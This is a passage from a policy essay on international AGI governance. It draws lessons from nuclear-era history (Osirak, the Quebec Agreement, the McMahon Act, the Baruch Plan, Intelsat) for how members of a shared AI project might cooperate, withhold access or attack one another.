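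American officials studied air strikes and covert sabotage against China's nuclear program. A State Department analyst, Robert Johnson, argued that a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance of power much less than others feared and that bombing would only buy time. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack alone. China exploded its first device on 16 October. It contained enriched uranium, which surprised American analysts who had expected plutonium.

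The case is somewhat reassuring, because the United States had the means to bomb China's nuclear programme and chose to wait. But China was about to acquire only a few bombs while the United States had thousands, so the advance threatened American security but not American supremacy. A government that expected a rival's AI to cancel its own nuclear deterrent might be less patient. The mistake about the fuel is also a warning that intelligence can be wrong even about a high-priority target.

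#### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it started operating. The raid was a tactical success, and its defenders point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. But *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on Iraqi sources that became available after Saddam Hussein's fall, finds that before the raid Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a weapon, without a firm plan or a well-organised effort. Afterwards, Saddam launched a weapons programme, hidden from international inspectors, that relied on enriching uranium. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

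If this account is right, the strike removed one route to a weapon but strengthened Saddam's desire for one. He might have made the same decision eventually, so nobody can be sure how much the raid changed. An attack on an AI project could have a similar effect. The leader's government might take over its companies, move their work to secret sites and end any foreign access. The followers would gain some time but know less about the leader's work.

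The delay caused by sabotage or an attack would also vary with the cause of the breakthrough. If the breakthrough required a huge data centre, the leader might need years to replace the chips. If it came from an idea, the researchers would still know it and could resume work as soon as they found enough compute.

### Would membership in a shared project make an attack less likely?

The strongest reason to think a joint project would make an attack less likely is that better information would prevent some false alarms. Mueller lists three ways to avert an attack on an AGI project: protect it so that the attack would fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the potential attacker. Reassurance can include being open about the work or sharing the technology, and a joint project would do both.

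Members would also lose something by attacking. A state that bombed a joint data centre would destroy its own investment and might kill its own scientists. If it received 50 a year from the project, that income would end along with the leader's. But this deterrent disappears once the followers expect the leader to shut them out anyway, which is the commitment problem again.

Osirak also suggests that foreign staff and inspectors protect a site only against states that believe what they report. France supplied the Iraqi reactor, French technicians worked there, and Iraq had accepted international inspections. Israel, which wasn't a partner in the project and didn't trust the inspections, bombed it anyway. It attacked on a Sunday, when it expected the foreigners to be away, but killed a French engineer.

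In other ways, membership could make an attack easier. A partner would know where the important equipment was, how the systems worked and which people were hard to replace. Its employees might already have access that a foreign spy would spend years trying to obtain. If the project put most of its compute in one or two places to save money, it would also be a better target than a dozen competing companies.

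Members would also learn of a breakthrough earlier than outsiders, who might hear of it only when it was too late to respond. Months of warning could give members time to negotiate, but could also tempt a frightened member to attempt sabotage while it might still work, especially if the rules gave it no quick way to get a response from the others. This risk would be lower if the project had already agreed to pause after a major advance.

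In the most likely kind of project, an American-led group of allies, one member is very unlikely to launch a military attack on another. The members have similar interests and mostly depend on the United States for their defence. An aggrieved partner would also have milder options, such as withdrawing staff or cutting power to a site it hosted. Covert sabotage is more plausible because the culprit could hope to remain a member.

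Outsiders are a bigger danger. A project that combined the compute and talent of many countries could look more threatening to China or Russia than any one company does, without revealing any more about its progress. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Data centres in smaller member states could be the first targets. The strikes on Amazon's sites hurt banks and their customers in the Gulf, although the servers belonged to an American company.

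Admitting China would address this threat more directly, because its government would see the work and share in the results. But it would also put the two states with the most reason to fear each other inside the same laboratory, where each could learn how to damage it.

Members could instead try to make a breakthrough by an outsider or a partner less frightening. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter rapidly improving AI-enabled weapons, without relying on winning the race or slowing it down. In a shared project, this could mean giving every member early use of new systems to repair its networks and protect its military communications. A follower that expected to survive the leader's next advance would be under less pressure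 to attack before that advance arrived.

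## What happened when allies shared nuclear work and one pulled ahead?

The United States and Britain worked on the atomic bomb together during the Second World War, but the United States then kept most of its nuclear knowledge from Britain for more than a decade. In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped China towards a bomb but stopped before China had one. These are probably the closest precedents for a shared AI project in which one member pulls far ahead. Two cases can't establish a rule, but the British and American archives are unusually full, so historians can trace what each government wanted and had promised.

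| Period | Who was ahead | What the United States needed | What Britain needed | What was binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Britain | British calculations | Factories and materials | Nothing |
| 1942 to mid-1943 | United States | Very little | Data from American plants | Nothing |
| August 1943 to 1945 | United States | Some scientists, help in buying uranium | A place in the project | The Quebec Agreement |
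| 1946 to early 1948 | United States | Uranium, release from a British veto | Designs for plants | American law |
| 1948 to 1957 | United States | Air bases | Weapons data | American law and a limited understanding |
| From 1958 | United States | Stronger allies against the Soviet Union | Weapon designs, materials, a submarine reactor | A public agreement backed by American law |

### Britain's early lead

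In spring 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a moderate amount of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would make an extremely efficient explosive. A committee of senior scientists, code-named MAUD, then studied the idea for a year. The *MAUD Committee Report* (1941), excerpted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, concluded that a bomb with 25 pounds of uranium-235 would equal 1,800 tons of TNT. The committee thought the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. It had heard that American scientists were working mostly on uranium as a source of power.

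The report had a large effect in Washington. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, received a draft in July 1941, days after a disappointing American study, according to OSTI's *The MAUD Report*, a US government history. President Roosevelt soon proposed a joint project. Brown recounts in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that the British, who thought they were ahead in the science, showed no enthusiasm for it. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had already warned that whoever owned a plant for enriching uranium could dictate terms to the rest of the world, and he did not want Britain to be at a neighbour's mercy, however much he trusted that neighbour.

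Britain's lead was in ideas, though, and a bomb also required industry on an enormous scale. The MAUD committee put the cost of a plant at £5 million. The American programme, the Manhattan Project, eventually spent about $2 billion on several routes to the bomb, roughly a hundred times as much at the exchange rate of the day. By the summer of 1942 Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, told Churchill that the country's pioneering research was "a dwindling asset". A country with excellent AI researchers but few chips could end up in the same position, because its ideas are worth less to a partner that has already learned them.

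### The cut-off and the Quebec Agreement

By late 1942 the Americans no longer needed much from Britain. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, persuaded Roosevelt and his scientific advisers to strictly limit the exchange of information. According to the encyclopedia article *Quebec Agreement*, Roosevelt agreed in December that Britain should receive only what it could use during the war, even if this delayed American work. If that is accurate, the United States was willing to slow its own work to keep an ally from gaining too much.

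Churchill and Roosevelt ended the stand-off in August 1943 at a conference in Quebec. The text, Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), contains these main promises:

- neither country would use the bomb against the other;
- neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent;
- neither would pass information to third parties unless both agreed;
- Britain would accept whatever share of the post-war commercial benefits the American president considered fair.

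A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would set the programme of work and allocate scarce materials. Its members would tell one another everything. Scientists would share research fully with colleagues in the same field, but exchanges about large plants, which Britain had been unable to build, would depend on separate arrangements that the committee had to approve.

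The committee was active. Minutes by its secretaries, Bundy and Makins, show that members discussed in 1945 what the president should tell Stalin about the bomb. Britain also consented through the committee to the bomb's use against Japan, and British scientists joined the laboratories in America. But the agreement had no terms for sharing information after the war and no penalty for breaking it, and its stated purpose was the common safety "in the present War".

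### Promises that few people had seen

Churchill tried to close the gap in September 1944, when he and Roosevelt initialled a short memorandum at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. The text is reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944); "tube alloys" was the British code name for the bomb project. Under the memorandum, full collaboration for military and commercial purposes was to continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". On paper, the United States could not end the collaboration alone, which is the protection a trailing partner would most want.

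Roosevelt never disclosed his memorandum with Churchill to any member of his government, as Brown notes, and he died seven months after it was written. According to a footnote in the State Department's edition of the memorandum, the responsible American officials then had no authenticated text, and Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask London for a photocopy. The promise had rested on a friendship between the two leaders, and by the end of July 1945 neither was in office.

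Few people knew of the Quebec Agreement. Churchill sent a copy to the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, for his "most secret information" (Churchill Archives Centre, 1943). Britain did not publish the text until 1954, as a parliamentary paper (UK Parliament, *Articles of agreement governing collaboration*, 1943).

President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and King, made a fresh promise in November 1945, signing a memorandum that expressed their desire for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Within months, Truman and Attlee disagreed about what the phrase meant. According to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, Attlee argued that Britain had voluntarily given up its own work during the war and was now entitled to information that would help it catch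 up. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him it obliged the United States to help Britain build a plutonium reactor.

American negotiators also objected that a new agreement might have to be registered with the United Nations and published, which could upset talks on international control of atomic energy. They worried too that a plant in Britain would be vulnerable in a future war. These objections may have been sincere, but all of them were reasons to give Britain less. Attlee complained that Washington cooperated readily on raw materials, which benefited the United States, but not on sharing information, which would have benefited Britain.

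### The McMahon Act

In August 1946 Truman signed US Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), usually called the McMahon Act, which ended most of the sharing. It forbade sharing information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also restricted data on weapons, the production of material for them and nuclear power. Anyone who passed this "restricted data" to a foreign country intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

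The law made an exception for international arrangements, but defined these as treaties approved by the Senate or agreements "hereafter approved by the Congress". Roosevelt and Truman had made their promises without either kind of approval, so the wartime agreements did not exempt Britain from the new law.

Senator McMahon told Churchill in 1952, "If we had seen this Agreement, there would have been no McMahon Act," according to an encyclopedia article, *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. He was talking to an aggrieved ally six years after the Act, so he may have said it partly to be polite. When members of the congressional atomic energy committee learned of the wartime terms in 1947, they were dismayed that Britain had a veto over the American bomb and was receiving half the uranium shipped from the Congo. Had Congress seen the Quebec Agreement earlier, it might have honoured it,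 or it might equally have cancelled the veto a year or two sooner. Either way, Britain would have known whether it could rely on American help before it gave up its own work, or at least before it planned its post-war programme around that help.

### Britain spends its one lever

Britain still had uranium. A July 1946 arrangement divided new ore equally between the two countries, and because Britain had no plants yet, its stocks grew while the American programme ran short. The United States reopened negotiations in November 1947. According to Arneson, its aims included disposing of the stockpile in Britain, restricting future storage there and securing a satisfactory share of the Congo's production.

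The result, in January 1948, was an understanding known as the *modus vivendi*. It replaced the Quebec Agreement, ending the British veto, and gave the United States most of the available ore. Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed, but in practice received less than it wanted. It had traded ore that the United States needed for promises of information, and the United States could decide later how much to share. When Britain asked for complete collaboration after the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, it had much less to bargain with.

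A member that supplied an AI project with electricity or chipmaking machines could make the same mistake by accepting a single large payment for them. It would do better to supply them in instalments, each only after it had received access in return.

### Britain's own bomb, and Sputnik

The British government secretly decided to build its own weapon in January 1947. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, told the ministers, "We could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly of this new development." Brown concludes that Britain acted partly from fear of the Soviet Union, but also because it distrusted the United States and wanted to remain a great power. Britain tested a plutonium device in October 1952, five years and nine months after the decision. William Penney, the physicist who led the work, had been at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and could still use what he had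 learned there despite the McMahon Act.

A month later, the United States tested its first thermonuclear (hydrogen) device, a far more powerful type. Britain had only just matched what the United States had achieved in 1945, and in 1954 it decided to build a hydrogen bomb as well.

Sharing resumed gradually. Congress loosened the law slightly with *Public Law 235* (1951) and again in 1954, and the United States and Britain signed a limited agreement on military atomic information in 1955. In 1956 the US Air Force decided to share some of its targeting plans with the Royal Air Force, whose new bombers were coming into service. The Suez crisis that autumn, when Washington refused to support the British and French attack on Egypt, interrupted the talks.

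Then, on 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch suggested that Soviet missiles were better than American ones and could threaten American bombers on the ground. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, visited the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, five days later. Macmillan wrote to President Eisenhower the next day, as the US State Department's *Editorial Note* records, and soon urged him to pool their efforts. By 25 October the two leaders had issued the *Declaration of Common Purpose* (American Presidency Project, 1957), in which Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to amend the atomic energy law.

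That day they also initialled a secret memorandum of understanding, which the US State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1957) mentions but does not print. But unlike Roosevelt, Eisenhower had committed himself in public, and he then took the matter to Congress, expecting resistance. The New York Times wrote, in a report preserved by the Papers Past newspaper archive, that the administration would fight for the amendment "with the indirect assistance of the Soviet sputnik". Congress passed it in the summer of 1958, and on 3 July the two governments signed the agreement that Macmillan had called "the great prize".

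### What the 1958 agreement promised

The *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1959) begins by stating that Britain and the United States had both made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Britain would receive classified information to improve its weapon designs, and could buy a complete nuclear propulsion plant for a submarine, with enriched uranium to fuel it. An amendment in May 1959 also let it buy weapon components, as Macmillan told Parliament (Hansard, *Atomic energy anglo american agreement*). Other American allies soon got narrower agreements.

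The leader kept a good deal of discretion. Each country shares only what it judges will help its own defence without unreasonable risk, and it passes on weapon design information only when it considers this necessary. Neither country may hand over a complete nuclear weapon. A country can end the exchange of information with a year's notice, but only at the end of the first ten years or of any five-year term after that.

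The arrangement has nevertheless lasted. IPFM's *US-UK Mutual Defense Agreement (2024)* (2024) compiles amendments up to July of that year. The arrangement may have lasted partly because it requires so little of the leader that the leader has rarely had reason to leave. The follower has gained access but become dependent on the leader. A British defence paper, *UK Nuclear Defence Policy and Weapons Plan 1987* (2024), acknowledges that Britain relied increasingly on the United States for parts of its nuclear programme. The Defence Secretary had asked how easily Washington could abandon its obligations.

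### The Soviet Union and China

On 15 October 1957, eight days before Eisenhower and Macmillan began their talks in Washington, the Soviet Union made a larger promise to China. In a secret accord, it agreed to provide a prototype atomic bomb and the technical data China needed to make its own. Nikita Khrushchev had survived an attempt to remove him that summer and wanted Chinese support at a meeting of communist parties in Moscow in November, so he probably made the offer partly to win that support. Soviet specialists were already helping China build its nuclear industry.

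Relations between China and the Soviet Union worsened quickly. In 1958 Mao Zedong angrily rejected Soviet proposals for a joint submarine fleet and a shared naval radio station, which he saw as attempts to control China. His shelling of islands held by Taiwan the same year alarmed Khrushchev, who was seeking better relations with Washington. In June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote that it would not deliver the prototype bomb, citing its talks with the United States and Britain on banning nuclear tests. It withdrew its advisers from China in the summer of 1960.

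Chinese leaders named their own bomb project 596, after the refusal in June 1959. They tested a device in October 1964, using uranium from an enrichment plant at Lanzhou that they had begun building with Soviet help. American officials had considered attacking the programme. Moscow and Beijing never resumed their nuclear partnership.

### How well does the pattern hold?

These events may follow a cycle in which the leader stops sharing once it no longer needs the partner, the partner builds its own weapon, and the leader resumes sharing when the partner has something to offer.

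The opening of this cycle fits the American decision of 1942 well. It fits 1946 less well because the United States still needed British cooperation on uranium, and kept seeking it while withholding designs. In the Chinese case, Moscow's large technical lead hardly changed between 1957 and 1959, but the political value of pleasing Mao fell. The cycle covers both cases only if "need" includes diplomatic support, and with a definition that broad it is hard to imagine a cut-off that wouldn't fit.

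An excluded partner doesn't always build its own weapon. Canada sat on the Combined Policy Committee, supplied uranium and, like Britain, lost access to American nuclear information under the McMahon Act, but it never built a bomb. It had less ambition than Britain to be a great power and could rely on American protection. Most members of an American-led AI project would resemble Canada more than Britain.

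Cooperation returned in only one of the two cases, and a bomb alone wasn't enough to restore it. Britain waited almost six years after its first test for an agreement. France tested a weapon in 1960 and got no comparable agreement on weapon design. Britain could also offer bases, bombers and experience with hydrogen bombs, which it tested successfully in November 1957, after the promise but before the agreement. The most abrupt change in Washington was increased fear of a third party. A breakthrough by a state outside an AI project could likewise make the project's leading member more willing to share with the others.

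### Spies, laws and friendship

Espionage is the most serious rival explanation for why the United States excluded Britain. It made the exclusion harsher and longer, and gave the Americans a respectable reason for it, but didn't start it. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while Congress was debating the McMahon bill, and strengthened the senators who wanted secrecy. The British physicist Alan Nunn May, who had worked on the wartime project in Montreal, went to prison. In February 1950, the exposure of Klaus Fuchs, a senior British scientist who had passed secrets from Los Alamos to Moscow, ended what small prospect remained of a joint programme. But Roosevelt had cut off information in 1942, well before these scandals, and Truman already knew about the Canadian ring when he signed his promise of "full and effective cooperation" in 1945.

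American law had a similar effect. It helps to explain why the exclusion lasted, and it suggests that a cut-off the leader writes into law may outlive the reasons for it. Eisenhower considered the restrictions on allies unreasonable from the start of his presidency in 1953, yet Britain gained few practical benefits for years. The law can't explain Truman's refusal to share plant designs in the spring of 1946, because that came months before the act took effect.

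Personal goodwill also mattered. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, Eisenhower told the atomic energy commissioner Willard Libby that exchange with Britain should be "full and generous", and recalled British help during the war. But he had felt that way before Sputnik and had not managed to change the law very much. Ideology explains the American decisions poorly, since the United States and Britain shared a language and a political outlook. It explains more about Moscow and Beijing, whose quarrel over how to deal with the West was ideological as well as strategic.

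### Why AI could turn out differently

Britain came out of the joint project in 1945 with knowledge but no plants and little of the material for a bomb. An AI partner that left with a copy of the weights would have a working system as soon as it found enough chips. Exclusion would therefore hurt it less at first, although its copy would become outdated as the leader improved the original. Washington could share physics and still withhold the factories, but an AI leader would have to act earlier, because once it had handed over the weights it would have little left to withhold except compute and the next model.

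Private companies also make AI different from the nuclear case. The McMahon Act gave the American government ownership of nearly all bomb material and the plants that produced it, so no firm lost foreign customers when the exchange stopped. AI developers have customers abroad and can lobby for them, which may be one reason the American order that cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 began to loosen within weeks. But a company may also hold the decisive knowledge without having signed any of its government's promises to allies.

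A follower in AI would also find it harder to prove that it had something to offer. Other countries could tell that Britain had exploded a bomb, but a good score on a public test might be weak evidence of a secret military ability.

The largest difference between the nuclear cases and AI may be how long a follower can afford to take. Britain and China each needed more than five years to build a bomb after their partners shut them out, and both could survive the wait because the leader's advantage, though large, never became decisive. An AI follower that started seven months behind might catch up much sooner if progress stayed steady. But if automated research made the leader five times as fast, a follower that took as long as Britain to recover would end up 25 years behind, measured at the ordinary pace of progress.

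## Why did the Baruch Plan fail and Intelsat last?

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, offering to hand its atomic plants, and eventually its bombs, to a United Nations agency, but the negotiations failed. In 1964 the United States and its allies created Intelsat, an international organisation that owned communications satellites and lasted in that form until 2001. The United States was already far ahead when each negotiation began, so the two cases show how states bargain after one of them has made a breakthrough.

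### An agency to own the dangerous plants

The UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, and the State Department asked five consultants for a plan that the United States could propose to it. They were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and four senior managers from industry and public utilities. After seven weeks of visits and interviews, they delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). Historians usually call it *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, who supervised the work for the State Department, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the group.

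The consultants concluded that inspectors alone could not keep countries from building bombs. Reactors for electricity and factories for weapons need the same uranium, so an inspector would often have to guess what the owner intended. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own every uranium mine, every refinery and every plant able to make bomb material. States and companies could run safer reactors and laboratories under licence. Any secret national enrichment plant would then be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what it was for. The authority's staff would also do advanced research, so they would know what to look for.

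The obvious weakness was that a government could seize the plants on its own soil. The consultants admitted that the authority could not defend the plants and that a UN guard would be little more than a token. They proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries so that none had much more than the others. If one government seized its share, the rest would have similar plants within their own borders. The consultants thought the seizing state would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war, and everyone would know what it had done. In the terms used for AI breakout, the detection lag would be close to zero and the breakout time at least a year.

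That year depended partly on the consultants' hope that they could "denature" uranium and plutonium by mixing in another isotope, so the material could fuel a reactor but would be hard to use in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the episode for lessons about AI, call the idea highly speculative and say that history has not borne it out. A state that seized a large stockpile might therefore have needed less time to make bombs than the consultants assumed.

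An AI project could spread its data centres in the same way, and a seizure would be just as visible. The year's warning would be much harder to reproduce. A data centre that had just finished training a model would contain the weights, and a government that took them intact would have the capability the same day. Spreading the data centres works better when an advance still needs months of computing, because the other members would have time to respond to a seizure.

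### Baruch's version

One side also had to give something up first. Under the consultants' plan, the authority would take control of raw materials first, then production plants, and finally weapons. The United States would share its knowledge in matching stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped rival up to a year of a five-year bomb programme. It also stressed that the plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. American plants would stay where they were during the transition, so, according to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the United States would be "in a favorable position" if the scheme collapsed halfway.

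President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the proposal to the UN commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work, and Zaidi and Dafoe describe several changes he made to the proposal. He left mining and refining to private industry, under licence or inspection. He wanted a survey of raw materials, including the Soviet Union's, as the first step. He also demanded swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and insisted that no great power be able to block it.

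The last demand concerned the veto, which lets any of the five permanent members stop the UN Security Council from acting. An Australian diplomatic cable, *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, quotes Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that the audience applauded, but that delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

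Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought Baruch was wrong to fight over the veto. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote, and a vote would not make that war any less terrible. But Baruch had told the public that removing the veto was essential, so he found it hard to compromise.

The survey was a more serious obstacle. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, complained that Moscow had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could learn what it wanted and then withdraw with little to lose.

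### The Soviet reply and the vote

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed roughly the reverse.

| | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|
| First major step | A survey of raw materials | A ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up in the last stage, with no date | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishment | International, with no veto | Under each country's own laws |
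| Security Council veto | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |
| Who loses most if the process stops halfway | Soviet Union | United States |

Neither side was likely to accept the other's first step. Historians think the Soviet Union never expected the United States to agree to Gromyko's terms and made the offer mainly for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme. In December 1946 ten members voted for the American plan and none against, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. An agreement to control atomic energy could not work without the Soviet Union, so the abstentions meant the plan failed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

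### Why the talks failed

A better schedule might have helped. The commission's mandate, which Baruch quoted in the speech published as *The Baruch Plan*, called for separate stages, each giving the world enough confidence to begin the next, but it didn't settle who would take the first risk. The two sides would also have made very different concessions. The United States could rebuild a bomb it had destroyed, but once the Soviet Union had revealed where its mines were, it could not make that information secret again. In its first detailed attack on Baruch's proposal, *Pravda* asked why the Americans should go on making bombs through most of the process.

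Almost nobody knew how much those bombs were worth as a concession. American military planners assumed in January 1946 that the United States had 196, when it had about seven. Truman was shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how few there were. If the United States had admitted how few it had, Moscow might have thought early disarmament less urgent, but it would also have learned that the American threat was weaker than it looked.

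Distrust made every schedule harder to accept. The two governments were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and Soviet spies had penetrated the wartime bomb project. Zaidi and Dafoe also point out that any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack, a problem that better relations would have eased but not removed. Fear of such an attack was reasonable, because several American generals and well-known writers favoured a preventive strike. One of the main obstacles to a strike was that military planners didn't know where to aim, and a survey of Soviet mines and plants would have given them much of that information.

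Stalin probably wanted a bomb whatever the terms, though historians know less about Soviet decisions than American ones. After Hiroshima he committed the country fully to building one, and he disliked the idea of foreign inspectors. At a meeting of foreign ministers in Moscow in December 1945, the Soviet side put atomic energy last on a long agenda, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The introduction to a collection of Soviet documents, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, says that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. Forty years later, with the benefit of hindsight, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

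Washington was reluctant too. It had sent most of its soldiers home and relied on the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe. It also expected to keep its monopoly for years, so it had little reason to make concessions for a deal. Military planners assumed in one war plan that the monopoly would probably last until 1956, and General Groves of the Manhattan Project wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union lacked the industry and skills to come close to matching the American effort. By the middle of 1946 the administration had given up any real hope of a deal and was negotiating so that Moscow would get the blame for the failure.

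Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The two governments' reluctance probably mattered most, because either could have refused even a perfectly balanced schedule. Sequencing also gave each a respectable reason to refuse. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that more competent diplomacy would have changed the result, and think success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military power, or Stalin's death in 1945 and a more accommodating successor.

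### What the episode suggests about AI

Zaidi and Dafoe draw the encouraging lesson that a frightening new technology can make governments consider ideas that would normally seem naive, and that even hard-headed officials may support them. Within a year of Hiroshima, a scheme to put the world's uranium and its most dangerous nuclear plants under an international agency had become the basis of official American policy. But such support can be shallow. Baruch and his advisers backed international control only as long as the United States did not have to make substantial compromises.

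Overconfidence may be a particular danger after an AI breakthrough. A leading member that expects its advantage to last will offer its partners little, and it may be wrong, as the Americans were about the Soviet bomb. Secrecy protects an advance but also makes such mistakes more likely. American generals were wrong by a factor of almost thirty about their own stockpile, so a government could easily misjudge how far ahead of its partners a secret laboratory was.

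Zaidi and Dafoe list several differences that could make AI harder to control than atomic energy. Private companies lead AI development, outsiders find it harder to check, and AI accidents are harder to imagine than a destroyed city. Zaidi and Dafoe also observe that once a country can survive a first strike and retaliate, extra nuclear weapons are worth less to it, so it can have far fewer than its rival and still be safe. Nobody has identified a similar point for AI, so a trailing partner might never feel that it had enough. But today's great powers know more about one another than Washington and Moscow did in 1946, and their economic systems are less opposed.

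### How Intelsat began

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) recounts the history of the satellite consortium. By 1961 the Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into orbit, but the United States was well ahead in communications satellites. President Kennedy wanted a success that other countries would notice. In May he promised Congress both a global satellite system and a man on the moon in the same speech.

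The telephone company AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States, was already planning its own system of medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations. The system would probably have served mainly rich countries, where most of the calls were. The US government also wanted poorer countries to join, partly to draw them away from Soviet influence, and the armed forces liked the simpler ground stations that would work with satellites in fixed positions. In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to build a global system with other nations. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

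The United States committed itself to sharing the system without first consulting its allies. It then kept the talks small, leaving out the UN because it feared Soviet delay there and expected poorer countries to insist on one vote each. It brought in Canada, Japan and Australia to counterbalance the Europeans, who considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. In August 1964, two years after the law creating Comsat, the governments signed interim agreements that established Intelsat.

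Comsat managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. A committee of members supervised it, with votes in proportion to expected use. These were the main rules:

- The United States began with 60.1% of the votes.
- Countries that joined later could have no more than 17% between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion.
- Fourteen kinds of important decision needed American support and another 12.5% of the votes.
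- For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra 12.5% fell to 8.5% if members could not agree within 60 days.

Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%. With their help the United States could eventually overrule Europe on spending and launches, but it could never decide important questions alone. Forethought says the American share could not fall below 50.5%, but reducing 60.1% by 17% gives 49.9%, so one of these figures is probably slightly off. Either way, the United States could block any important decision. In practice, the members decided most things unanimously.

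Intelsat's members put up capital and paid for what they used. In exchange they got satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the system's inventions and technical data. They could also own their ground stations. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

### A leader that gave up control

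The interim agreements required the members to negotiate permanent ones, largely as a concession to the Europeans, who expected to have more bargaining power once their own technology had improved. The Americans also expected the Europeans' position to strengthen, and tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. They cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite, and were willing to have less say afterwards.

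The talks opened in Washington in 1969 and took more than two years. Japan and Australia produced the compromise that ended the deadlock, and the permanent agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40%, however much of the system the United States used. Management passed from Comsat to Intelsat itself in a transition that ended in 1979. The agreements also added an assembly in which every country had one vote, alongside the bodies that voted by share.

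The United States, Intelsat's strongest member, agreed in advance to become weaker and then did, but its lead was greatest at the start and everyone expected it to shrink. By 1969 it was conceding influence that it would have struggled to keep anyway. The commitment problem would be more severe after an AI breakthrough, because the member that made the breakthrough would have to honour its promise as its power grew. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to make a similar trade over AI if its dominance increased with time.

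A decline in the leader's power isn't enough to explain why the Baruch Plan failed and Intelsat lasted, because the atomic consultants also expected the American monopoly to end, within five to twenty years. The United States had more to fear from Soviet parity in 1946, since a Soviet atomic arsenal could destroy American cities, while a stronger European satellite industry would only take some contracts from American companies.

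### Competing systems and the end of public ownership

Intelsat's founders wanted a single global system, and the interim agreements did not allow members to set up regional ones. The Americans tried to keep this rule in the permanent agreements. Those agreements still referred to a single system, but they included a procedure for setting up separate ones.

At first this made little difference, because nobody else could easily launch a satellite. The only practical rockets outside the Soviet bloc were American, and from 1965 a presidential directive barred launches of rival communications satellites from the United States. France and Germany used an American rocket to launch their regional satellite in 1974. Europe's own launcher, Ariane, first flew in 1979, and the European satellite organisation Eutelsat launched its first satellite in 1983. The Soviet alternative to Intelsat, Intersputnik,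 stayed small.

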